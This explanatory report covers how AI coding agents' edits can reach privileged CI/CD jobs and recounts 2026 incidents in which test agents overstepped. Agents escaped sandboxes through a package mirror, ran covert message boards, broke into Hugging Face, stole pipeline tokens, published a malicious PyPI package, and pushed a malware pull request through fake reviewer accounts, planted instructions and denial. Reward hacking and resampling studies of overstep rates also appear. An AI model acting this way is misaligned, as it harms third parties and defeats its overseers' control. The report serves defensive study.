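# Manipulation of CI/CD pipelines and software dependencies by AI coding agents

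## How an agent's code comes to run with higher privileges

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and proposes code changes with little step-by-step direction. The files belong to a repository, which stores a project's code and its history. Most working repositories feed a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, a set of automated jobs that build, test, release and deploy the software when its code changes. These jobs need credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a job or an agent act on another system. For example, a release job needs the right to publish a package under the company's name. The agent that wrote the code usually doesn't have this right, but the release job builds and runs the agent's code, and while that code runs, it can use whatever the job can use.

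Open-source projects had this problem long before agents, when strangers began sending them code. Agents increase the amount of code and remove people from the intermediate steps. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, sorts coding tools into six levels, from L0 (autocomplete) to L5 (an agent that starts tasks on its own). At L3 the tool begins to execute commands instead of only suggesting them, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At L4 a person no longer approves each step and sees only the finished result, typically a pull request (a proposed code change that others can review before merging it). The level depends on how a team uses the agent, so the same product can work at L2 when a developer supervises it and at L4 when it runs unattended in the cloud.

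### An example repository

A fictional company keeps a web service for sending invoices in a repository. A dependency is a package, usually written by outsiders, that a program needs to build or run. The team chose the service's 40 direct dependencies, and those packages bring in another 560 through dependencies of their own, for a total of 600.

A lockfile in the repository records the exact version and digest of all 600 dependencies. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version, ideally by its digest. The company's machines currently download packages straight from the public registry. The company could add a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores packages so that other machines need not contact the registry.

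The project is hosted on GitHub and uses its pipeline product, GitHub Actions, which runs each job on a machine called a runner. Three workflow files in the repository define which jobs run, when, and with what permissions. The test workflow runs on pull requests. The release workflow runs after a merge and produces a build output, or artifact. Here the artifact is a container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run. The deploy workflow puts that image on the production servers. An agent working at L4 opens 20 pull requests a day, or about 100 in a working week.

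| Stage | Where code runs | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's workspace | A short-lived virtual machine | Permission to push to one branch |
| Pull request | Nowhere, until a person starts the test workflow | None |
| Test job | A fresh runner that GitHub hosts | The job's own token; a key to the company's private packages |
| Merge | Nowhere; a reviewer presses a button | The reviewer's account |
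| Release job | A fresh runner that GitHub hosts | A token that can write to the repository; the right to publish the image |
| Deployment | The company's own runner, inside its network | A cloud credential for the production servers |

### From the workspace to production

The workspace in this example follows the design of GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in a temporary environment where it can already run tests and linters (programs that check code for likely mistakes). GitHub lets it push to only one branch, restricts its internet access, and keeps the team's pipeline secrets out of its sessions, so running the invoice tests there exposes little. By contrast, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) point out in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that an agent on a developer's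 laptop has the same access as its user, including login credentials, and may therefore already hold the secrets that the pipeline was supposed to keep from it.

By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so opening a pull request runs no workflows until someone with write access presses a button. GitHub tells that person to be especially alert to changes in workflow files. The wait slows the agent down. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes it, and a team facing 20 pull requests a day has an obvious reason to use it. Even with the setting on, the agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who requested the work cannot approve it.

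When the test job starts, GitHub creates a token for it that is limited to the one repository and expires when the job ends. The job's other access depends on where the pull request came from. When a stranger proposes changes from a fork, a separate copy of the repository, GitHub makes the token read-only and withholds other secrets. An agent commonly pushes to a branch inside the repository instead, and GitHub's *Compromised runners* makes clear that the limits on forks do not apply to such branches. In the invoice repository, code that nobody has reviewed therefore runs in a job that can access the key to the private packages.

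Merging code does not run it, but jobs triggered by a push to the main branch, including the release job, run with elevated trust because only collaborators can push there. Many release jobs have published with a long-lived token stored in the repository's secrets. The JavaScript registry npm is now ending that practice for tokens that skip two-factor authentication. GitHub, which runs npm, expects such tokens to lose the power to publish directly around January 2027 (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Automated publishers are to move to trusted publishing, in which the registry recognises the pipeline job itself, or to staged publishing, in which a person approves each release. Trusted publishing removes a token that someone could steal and use elsewhere, but it does little about bad code inside the release job, because the registry trusts that job.

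A team can protect deployment secrets by tying them to a named environment such as "production" and requiring a reviewer's approval before a job can read them, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. One approval is enough even if the team lists six reviewers, and administrators can bypass the rule unless the team forbids it. Runners that GitHub hosts are clean virtual machines that are discarded after the job, but GitHub warns that untrusted code can compromise a company's own runner in a way that lasts beyond the job. Such runners usually have access to internal networks and may keep cached credentials, according to the *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from the security non-profit OWASP. The invoice company has put its most powerful credential on a runner of this kind, which is common because production servers often accept connections only from inside the company's network.

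### Building, testing and installing all execute code

Review before merging protects the release and deploy jobs if the reviewer notices the problem. It comes too late to protect the test job, because reviewers want to see the test results before they decide.

Finding out whether software works requires running it. Copying a pull request's files onto a runner executes nothing, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains, but the commands run afterwards can be dangerous. A standard test command reads its instructions from a file in the repository, so whoever last changed that file decides what the command does. The same goes for build and install commands, configuration files and the code's dependencies. Packages in the programming language Rust, for example, may include a build script that runs during compilation. The Rust Project's 2024 proposal *Explore sandboxed build scripts*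 acknowledges that these scripts can do "literally anything" by design, and calls comprehensive review of them impractical because new versions appear so quickly.

Many packages carry an install script, which is code that runs automatically when a machine installs the package. Until July 2026, npm ran these scripts without requiring approval. Version 12 made installation safer by running a dependency's install script only if the project has approved it. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), a developer reviews the packages that have scripts, and npm writes the decisions into a project file that the team commits to the repository. However, an agent that can edit the repository can edit the list of approvals in the same pull request that adds the package. Even if a package has no install script, its ordinary code runs as soon as a test loads it.

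GitHub has also tightened restrictions on `pull_request_target`, a trigger that starts workflows in response to a pull request and gives them access to the repository's secrets. These workflows are safe as long as they run only the main branch's code, but teams have repeatedly made them run code from outsiders' pull requests. In June 2026, GitHub changed its standard step for copying code onto a runner so that it refuses the common forms of this mistake, and it set December 2, 2026 as the date for blocking the trigger by default in public repositories that have no policy of their own (GitHub, 2026). Both measures are a response to outsiders, and the June change does not affect pull requests from within the same repository, where an agent's pull requests usually originate.

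### Five routes

An agent's edit can reach a more privileged job through build and test code, workflow files, third-party packages, substituted artifacts or caches, and deployment scripts. In MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, the entry *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* distinguishes changes to the pipeline's configuration file from changes to the files it calls, such as scripts and unit tests. The distinction matters to defenders because a rule that protects workflow files does not cover the much larger set of files they call.

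The simplest way for an agent's code to run with higher privileges is through build and test code. Suppose the agent edits the setup file for the invoice tests so that it prints "hello" in the log. The greeting appears the next time the test job runs, even though no workflow file has changed, and the process that prints it runs on the same machine as the job's token.

Editing a workflow file gives an agent more direct control. For an ordinary pull request, GitHub uses the workflow file from a trial merge of the pull request into its target branch, so the agent's edit takes effect in the test run, before the pull request is merged. The file also sets the permissions of the job's token, and a user with write access can raise them by editing the file.

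When an agent adds a third-party package, it writes only a name and a version, and outsiders supply the code. A package for formatting dates might bring in four others, each containing code that nobody at the company wrote and that can run when a test loads it. At lower levels of autonomy, a developer still has to decide to install the package, but Jha and colleagues note that from L3 the agent may do it alone. Attackers can also compromise a familiar package, as they did with Axios in March 2026. Workflow files also depend on ready-made steps that outsiders publish, and one compromised step can reach every secret configured for the repository.

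Substitution is harder to see because it doesn't change the source code. Jobs pass files to one another. One job may build an image that another publishes, or save intermediate results in a cache so that later jobs don't have to repeat the work. For example, the test job might build the invoice page with a banner reading "TEST" and save it in storage that the release job also reads. The released page would then carry the banner even though the merged source doesn't contain it, and a reviewer who read every line of the pull request would miss it. GitHub therefore advises teams to treat artifacts from other workflows as untrusted data. Teams can also check signed records of how an artifact was built.

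Agents have ordinary reasons to edit deployment scripts. According to *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), putting new application code into production frequently also means changing pipeline, container and infrastructure files. An agent asked to show the version number during deployment, for instance, might reword one message in the deploy script. If the test workflow never calls that script, the changed line first runs in the deploy job, where the production credential is available.

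### Four causes

The same edit can come about for quite different reasons. One example is a pull request in the invoice repository that gives the test job's read-only token write access.

An agent may give its code too many privileges by mistake, by copying an old example that grants too much, as many public examples do. If the code works, people have little reason to check its permissions. Jha and colleagues cite an evaluation of generated infrastructure files in which more than 90% deployed successfully but fewer than 10% passed the security checks.

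An outsider may also have hijacked the agent by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The outsider doesn't need access to the pipeline, only a way to put text in a bug report or web page that the agent will open. Injected instructions are hard to filter out because a repository's documentation legitimately contains instructions, such as the commands for installing the software. GitHub partly addresses this for Copilot by withholding comments from people without write access from the agent.

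In a third case, the agent oversteps while pursuing its assigned task. Its user asked it to get a failing job to pass. The job was failing because it lacked a permission, so the agent granted it. The agent made no technical mistake and nobody deceived it, but it crossed a limit that its user would have wanted to keep. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that were banned from using one command and found another way to perform the same function. They add that the ban fails whether the agent's intentions are good or bad. Reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, belongs here when the agent does it to complete its assignment, for instance by weakening a test instead of fixing the code.

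Finally, the agent may want the write access for a purpose that neither its user nor an outsider gave it. Vyskočil and colleagues list this as a separate risk from mistakes and prompt injection. This risk is also the hardest of the four to measure, because an agent with such a purpose could have reason to behave well whenever it expected somebody to check.

Some surveys use different categories. Jha and colleagues put manipulated agents and merely unreliable ones into a single class, "compromised agents". That is reasonable for some purposes. For example, keeping secrets out of a test job prevents them from leaking there, whatever the agent's aim. Other remedies depend on the cause. Clearer instructions may prevent an error or an overstep but give no assurance against a hidden aim. A filter on incoming text helps only against hijacking. A second AI model that reviews the first one's work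 may well catch mistakes, but planted text that tricked the first might also trick the second.

### When agents work on the infrastructure they run on

At the invoice company, a bad merge can harm invoices and customer data, but the agent's sandbox, the service that logs its sessions and the model itself belong to a supplier, in repositories that the agent cannot change. At an AI developer, agents may work on the code that launches agents, the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain them, or the pipeline that trains and releases the next model. For example, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub Actions, so a Copilot session with a task in the Actions source code would be proposing changes to the system it runs on.

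A weaker version of this loop exists in any repository with an instruction file for agents, such as AGENTS.md, because an agent that edits the file changes what later sessions read. In both settings, the order of changes matters. At an AI developer, one merged pull request could loosen the sandbox in which the agent's next session runs. Reviewers there have to consider what each change would allow the next one to do, which is harder than checking whether the code is correct.

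## What AI agents did to packages and pipelines in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that its AI agents had attacked real packages, repositories and servers. The agents were working on tasks their operators had set, but went far beyond what the operators wanted. They therefore count as agents that overstep, although some also did what hostile outsiders do, such as planting instructions for other agents to read.

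None of these agents was assigned to maintain a product's code. Most were doing hacking exercises, with fewer safeguards than a customer's agent would have. The incidents are better evidence of what an agent can do to packages and pipelines than of how often a coding agent would do it.

### OpenAI: a package mirror becomes a way out

OpenAI trains and tests its models in containers that give an agent ordinary tools and a way to install packages. To limit contact with the internet, OpenAI had the containers fetch packages from internal mirrors, one of which ran a self-hosted copy of JFrog's Artifactory. The technical report OpenAI published in August 2026 describes how agents misused that mirror from May to July.

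This arrangement is in principle stricter than the invoice company's direct downloads. But a mirror has to contact outside servers, which its users cannot do, and it keeps files in storage that many users share. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same credential for the mirror. An agent that found a way to misuse it could gain a route to the internet and a place to leave messages.

The trouble began during office and research tasks. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from Google Drive files that it couldn't reach, though OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the mirror fetch the files and failed, but the attempt left a file on the mirror. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file wrote a note to the mirror asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared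 credential let them write to the mirror, so they didn't need to exploit a vulnerability.

By May 26, agents had used information from this improvised message board to help find a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the mirror. An OpenAI team noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access at about the same time. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

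The next stage involved ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. On June 26, agents taking the test used another flaw to become administrators of the mirror, and over the following days they installed plugins that let them run commands on it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use made the mirror unavailable late on July 4. Responders found the unauthorised administrator account and the plugins only while investigating the outage.

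OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths the agents had exploited. It reported the vulnerability to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror came online, agents reached the internet through it again. The repair had closed the known routes, but agents could still connect to the mirror, which could still connect to the internet.

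The agents made a new message board the same day, this time by creating folders on the mirror and putting their messages in the folder names. Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the main board had roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 of their messages and files by July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them took no part. Those that did could post using only the permissions they needed to install packages.

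### From the mirror to Hugging Face's pipeline

The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tests. On July 10, one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset there and shared them on the board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's production servers disclose their own credentials when they opened it. Agents then found a way to make those servers run code. Within 13 hours of first running code on one worker, they had administrator access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 workers in total and downloaded four private code repositories.

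The weakness resembled the one in a test job, except that Hugging Face's automated process opened outsiders' datasets instead of their pull requests.

On July 13, an agent used a key recovered from Hugging Face's systems to change a private repository, open a draft pull request and trigger a pipeline job. The job sent out a network signal that would tell the agent its code had run. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent was probing the pipeline and got access through a compromised GitHub App, an automated account that had permission to write code and pull requests. The job ran although nobody had merged the change, so a review before merging would have come too late to stop it.

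The pull request did not lead to a merge, release or deployment. OpenAI doesn't say that a reviewer stopped it, and it lists no credentials that the agent obtained through the job. The agents already had many Hugging Face credentials by then, so the episode added little to the damage.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, using a system of AI models that sorts security signals and groups related ones. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. By then it had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. It closed the code-execution paths in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. Because the intrusion had spread over a weekend, it also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach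 a responder within minutes on any day.

### A substituted image and stolen pipeline tokens

While some agents were attacking Hugging Face, others were attacking OpenAI's own software supply chain. From July 9, one agent tried to replace a container image in the mirror's cache to pass its test, which required running commands on a target machine. The test system would start that target from a trusted image, so controlling the image would give the agent control of the target without having to break in.

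Agents used a leaked credential they had found online to put a substitute image in an account on an outside storage service. A flaw in the mirror then let them store the substitute under the trusted image's name. OpenAI confirmed that the swap worked but found no evidence that any workload pulled or ran the substitute.

OpenAI's account doesn't identify a control that prevented the last step. If the test system had created or restarted a suitable target in the meantime, it could have fetched the substitute image and run it automatically. A job that requests an image by its digest instead of its name would reject the substitute.

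Agents also used a package to compromise the mirror itself. On July 13, they had it fetch and store a package for the programming language Ruby that they had written for the attack. A flaw in how the mirror processed Ruby packages let them run code on it and steal the key it used to sign administrator tokens. A mirror has to read the packages it stores, so it is exposed to some of the same dangers as the machines it serves.

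Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the signing key and code for forging tokens with it, which earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror's cache that needed no login. They used the key and code to become administrators again. The same day, agents exploited a publicly known Linux flaw to get from the mirror's container onto the machine it ran on.

Agents used a compromised machine to steal tokens for the CI/CD platform that served OpenAI's research containers. They also read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI describes no pipeline job that the agents started or altered with the stolen tokens. The access was still serious because the platform belonged to the environment in which the agents ran, and a later agent could have tried to change it, depending on what the tokens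 allowed.

An alert had gone off at 12:03 UTC that day, two hours and 40 minutes before the agents stole the pipeline tokens. Detection led to the discovery of the whole incident, but the agents moved faster than the responders, who began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. It disabled 311 mirror repositories that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that they had created and blocked ExploitGym from running. It later removed Artifactory from the research containers, and on July 25 it stopped training and running the model that had done most of the damage. It is also redesigning its network isolation more broadly. JFrog has fixed the mirror software. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that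 the release notes for the patched version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

### What the OpenAI agents wanted, and under what conditions

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on their tests by finding the solutions online, while METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to generate the secret strings that counted as correct answers. They held back from using them because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the strings in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. If that is right, hundreds of agents attacked another company to get around a check that did not exist. On either explanation, the agents were trying to get a passing score, which makes this a case of reward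 hacking.

Several conditions limit how far the case applies to ordinary coding agents. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work or the instructions that OpenAI gives its products. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that was trained to be highly persistent and never meant for release, although a version of the commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

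These conditions explain less of what happened in May. The agents that first misused the mirror were trying to get a spreadsheet and a protein file, and nobody had asked them to hack anything. But like the later agents, they had a task they couldn't complete with the access they had. A coding agent can easily end up in that position, for instance when a build needs a package the mirror doesn't carry.

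The evidence is stronger for some events than for others. METR read about 1,300 transcripts, with much help from AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. It did not set out to confirm OpenAI's own report, and its investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13. The only public account of the stolen pipeline tokens therefore comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

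### Anthropic: a malicious package on PyPI

OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company halted all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review. By the next day it had identified three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. One of the incidents involved a software package.

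The model in that run, Claude Mythos 5, was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the participant must break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercise around a fictional business. The model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but was given no limits on where it could look for the flag. In fact, it had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

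The model found setup instructions for new developers in the fictional company's files, which included installing a Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model decided to publish one containing code that would collect credentials, then wait for the fictional developers to install it. Anthropic thinks this might have been the intended solution if the registry had been simulated.

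The model took far longer to get an account than to form its plan. PyPI required an email address, and email providers required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that PyPI accepted. A later assessment by Anthropic includes a timeline of the run's 1,881 actions. The model settled on its plan within the first 70, but PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups kept it from publishing until about action 1,395.

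The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automated security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware.

One of the scanners held credentials that the code it was examining could access. The package sent them to the model, which used them to enter the security company's live database. The model had not been looking for this company and had no information that it existed. The scanner was built to run untrusted code, but its isolation did not protect the company because the credentials were inside the isolated environment.

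Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this while it was happening. The run ended when its session timed out, while the model was working on another malicious package. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by the time it published its findings on July 30, and neither had detected the intrusions.

Early in the run, the model called publishing the package on the real internet "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet it could reach was simulated. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures but has since concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless.

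One malicious package in 141,006 runs is not a meaningful rate, because the reviewers selected runs in which internet access might have been possible, and few of those would have given the agent any reason to publish a package. Their search also missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

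As in OpenAI's tests, the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, though the models had received their normal safety training. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. It has since expanded its monitoring, hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

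### AISI: a malicious pull request to a real project

AISI gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated computer network, and AISI tested seven models across two such networks in 122 runs.

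AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and 28, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, so Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five makes the behaviour look more regular than it was. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

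In the most serious case, an agent searched GitHub for terms related to its challenge and found an open-source project that it apparently took to be part of the exercise. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent then opened a pull request that claimed to fix a crash but contained malicious code. As an outsider, it needed a maintainer to accept the change, so it emailed both maintainers under invented identities and created a second GitHub account that posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code.

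It tried to influence machines as well. It hid instructions to coding agents in a GitHub bug report and left a fake automated message saying that the pull request was approved and waiting to be merged. This was prompt injection with an AI agent as the outside attacker. A coding agent that reads bug reports may therefore encounter hidden instructions that no human planned.

A GitHub user eventually warned publicly, "This PR should not be merged, it contains malware!" The agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the change. The episode lasted about 34.5 hours.

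A GitHub user outside the project had also become suspicious and run the code in an isolated container. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent briefly had full control inside that container and watched for GitHub credentials, but recovered nothing. AISI found no sign that the agent escaped the container. The user lost nothing because the container held nothing worth taking. The security company that ran the PyPI scanner had also isolated the suspect code, but it had left its database credentials in the container and lost them when the code took control.

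AISI found out on July 28, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, when its general network security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. It had nothing in place to monitor the agents' behaviour as the tests ran.

The prompts contributed to this behavior. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its intended scope. But some agents exceeded their scope even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told. AISI is still unsure when, or whether, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents did not need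 to break out of their sandbox and did not try to.

AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, live monitoring of its tests and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind. It has searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

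Of the three cases, this one most clearly supports human review, but the conditions favoured the reviewer. The pull request came from an unknown account, and a member of the public had called it malware. AISI considers that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. A reviewer at the invoice company would instead be looking at the ninth or tenth pull request of the day, from a tool the company pays for, about a change a colleague had requested.

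### Which controls failed and which held

Some of the worst possible outcomes did not happen, though no control is known to have prevented them. The last column of the table separates these cases from those where a control worked.

| Incident | Route | Control that failed | Control that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents reach the internet | Shared package mirror | Limits on what the mirror would fetch; the decision to let the June run continue | The block on direct connections, which agents bypassed through the mirror |
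| OpenAI: pipeline job at Hugging Face | Unmerged pull request in a private repository | Protection of the credential for writing code | None identified; no merge or release followed |
| OpenAI: substituted container image | The mirror's image cache | The link between an image's name and its contents | None identified; OpenAI found no workload that pulled the image |
| OpenAI: stolen pipeline tokens | The mirror, then the machine beneath it | Isolation of the mirror; clean-up of the stolen signing key | Monitoring raised an alert, but responders stopped the runs only after the theft |
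| Anthropic: malicious PyPI package | Third-party package | Isolation from the internet; PyPI's sign-up checks; one scanner's protection of its credentials | PyPI's automated removal, after about an hour |
| AISI: malicious pull request | Contribution from an outside account | Internet access without limits or live monitoring | The maintainer's refusal; a user's isolated container; general network monitoring |

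## Judging how likely an agent is to do this

The invoice company has to decide how far its pipeline can rely on the agent behaving well. It needs separate estimates of how likely the agent is to make an error, be hijacked, overstep or pursue a hidden aim. Developers have studied overstepping closely since the summer's incidents. They have less evidence about hijacking, and they rely heavily on argument when assessing hidden aims.

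### Mistakes about what is allowed

An agent can write working code and still be wrong about which systems it is allowed to access. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it found a real company with nearly the same name, broke in, downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

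Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines why. Researchers interrupted replays of the session to ask the model questions. The model said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time. When they asked who had authorised it, the model withdrew the claim every time.

The researchers also used a method called resampling. They cut the transcript shortly before a harmful step, edited what the model had just read, let the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it went ahead with the step. With no edits, Opus 4.7 acted against the real site in about 69% of continuations. Adding a domain record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were read-only. A firmer note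 from the operator cut the rate to zero.

A clear rule helps prevent this kind of mistake, so the invoice team should write down which repositories and services are off limits. But someone has to anticipate each case, because the agent probably won't ask. Opus 4.7 questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

### Instructions from outsiders and other agents

The studies of these incidents did not measure how easily an outsider can hijack a coding agent. The closest evidence comes from the message board that OpenAI's agents built. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90% joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their tasks. Some also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that other agents had asked for.

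These agents were acting on requests that they had found in shared storage and that their operators knew nothing about. This differed from ordinary prompt injection because nobody had to deceive them, and they shared a goal with the agents that wrote the requests.

Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack, with a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry it out. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs, which suggests that training strongly affects how a model responds to such an opportunity.

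The invoice company could not learn its own risk of hijacking even from a careful measurement, because outsiders choose the text its agent reads and can keep trying. If a planted instruction worked once in 100 attempts, someone who filed 100 bug reports containing it would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent. It is safer to assume that an agent that reads text from strangers will eventually follow some of the instructions in it.

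### What stopped Mythos 5 and what did not

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, added two alignment failures, or ways the models had not acted as intended: they had reasoned towards convenient conclusions and been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic conceded that it had been too quick to treat the models' statements as proof of their beliefs.

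Much of the evidence for this change came from resampling the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Just before the model committed to that plan, researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of continuations with or without the added signs.

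A blunter message worked better. When the model was told in one added line that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, it never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

Researchers also tried reminding the model to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A coding agent may read its instruction file hundreds of turns before a build fails, so a team shouldn't count on the agent to follow a rule in that file.

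Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly concluded this in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic suspects that already pursuing a course of action biased how the model read new evidence.

Resampling has weaknesses. The edited transcript may already contain misconduct that the model then continues, and Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to grade the results. The company has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. The rates also don't measure how often an agent would begin misconduct during ordinary work.

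The other incidents suggest a simple precaution, which is to give a coding agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish a job with the access it has. An internal Anthropic model began attacking strangers' machines after its target had shut down on schedule. Researchers replayed the moment it discovered the shutdown, this time offering a command that would end the task without penalty, and the model gave up within four turns every time. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its task, but the command was broken, and the model went on to break into a third party's system.

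### How often models overstep

To study these tendencies across more models, Anthropic built new simulations that ran from the beginning. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Others were software engineering, data work and operations tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary in coding, data and operations tasks |
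|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. The rates come from 150 runs and are likely higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

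In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the incident in which Mythos 5 had submitted a malicious pull request. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models. They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This stricter rule is better for a pipeline, where an agent might mistake a production database for a test copy.

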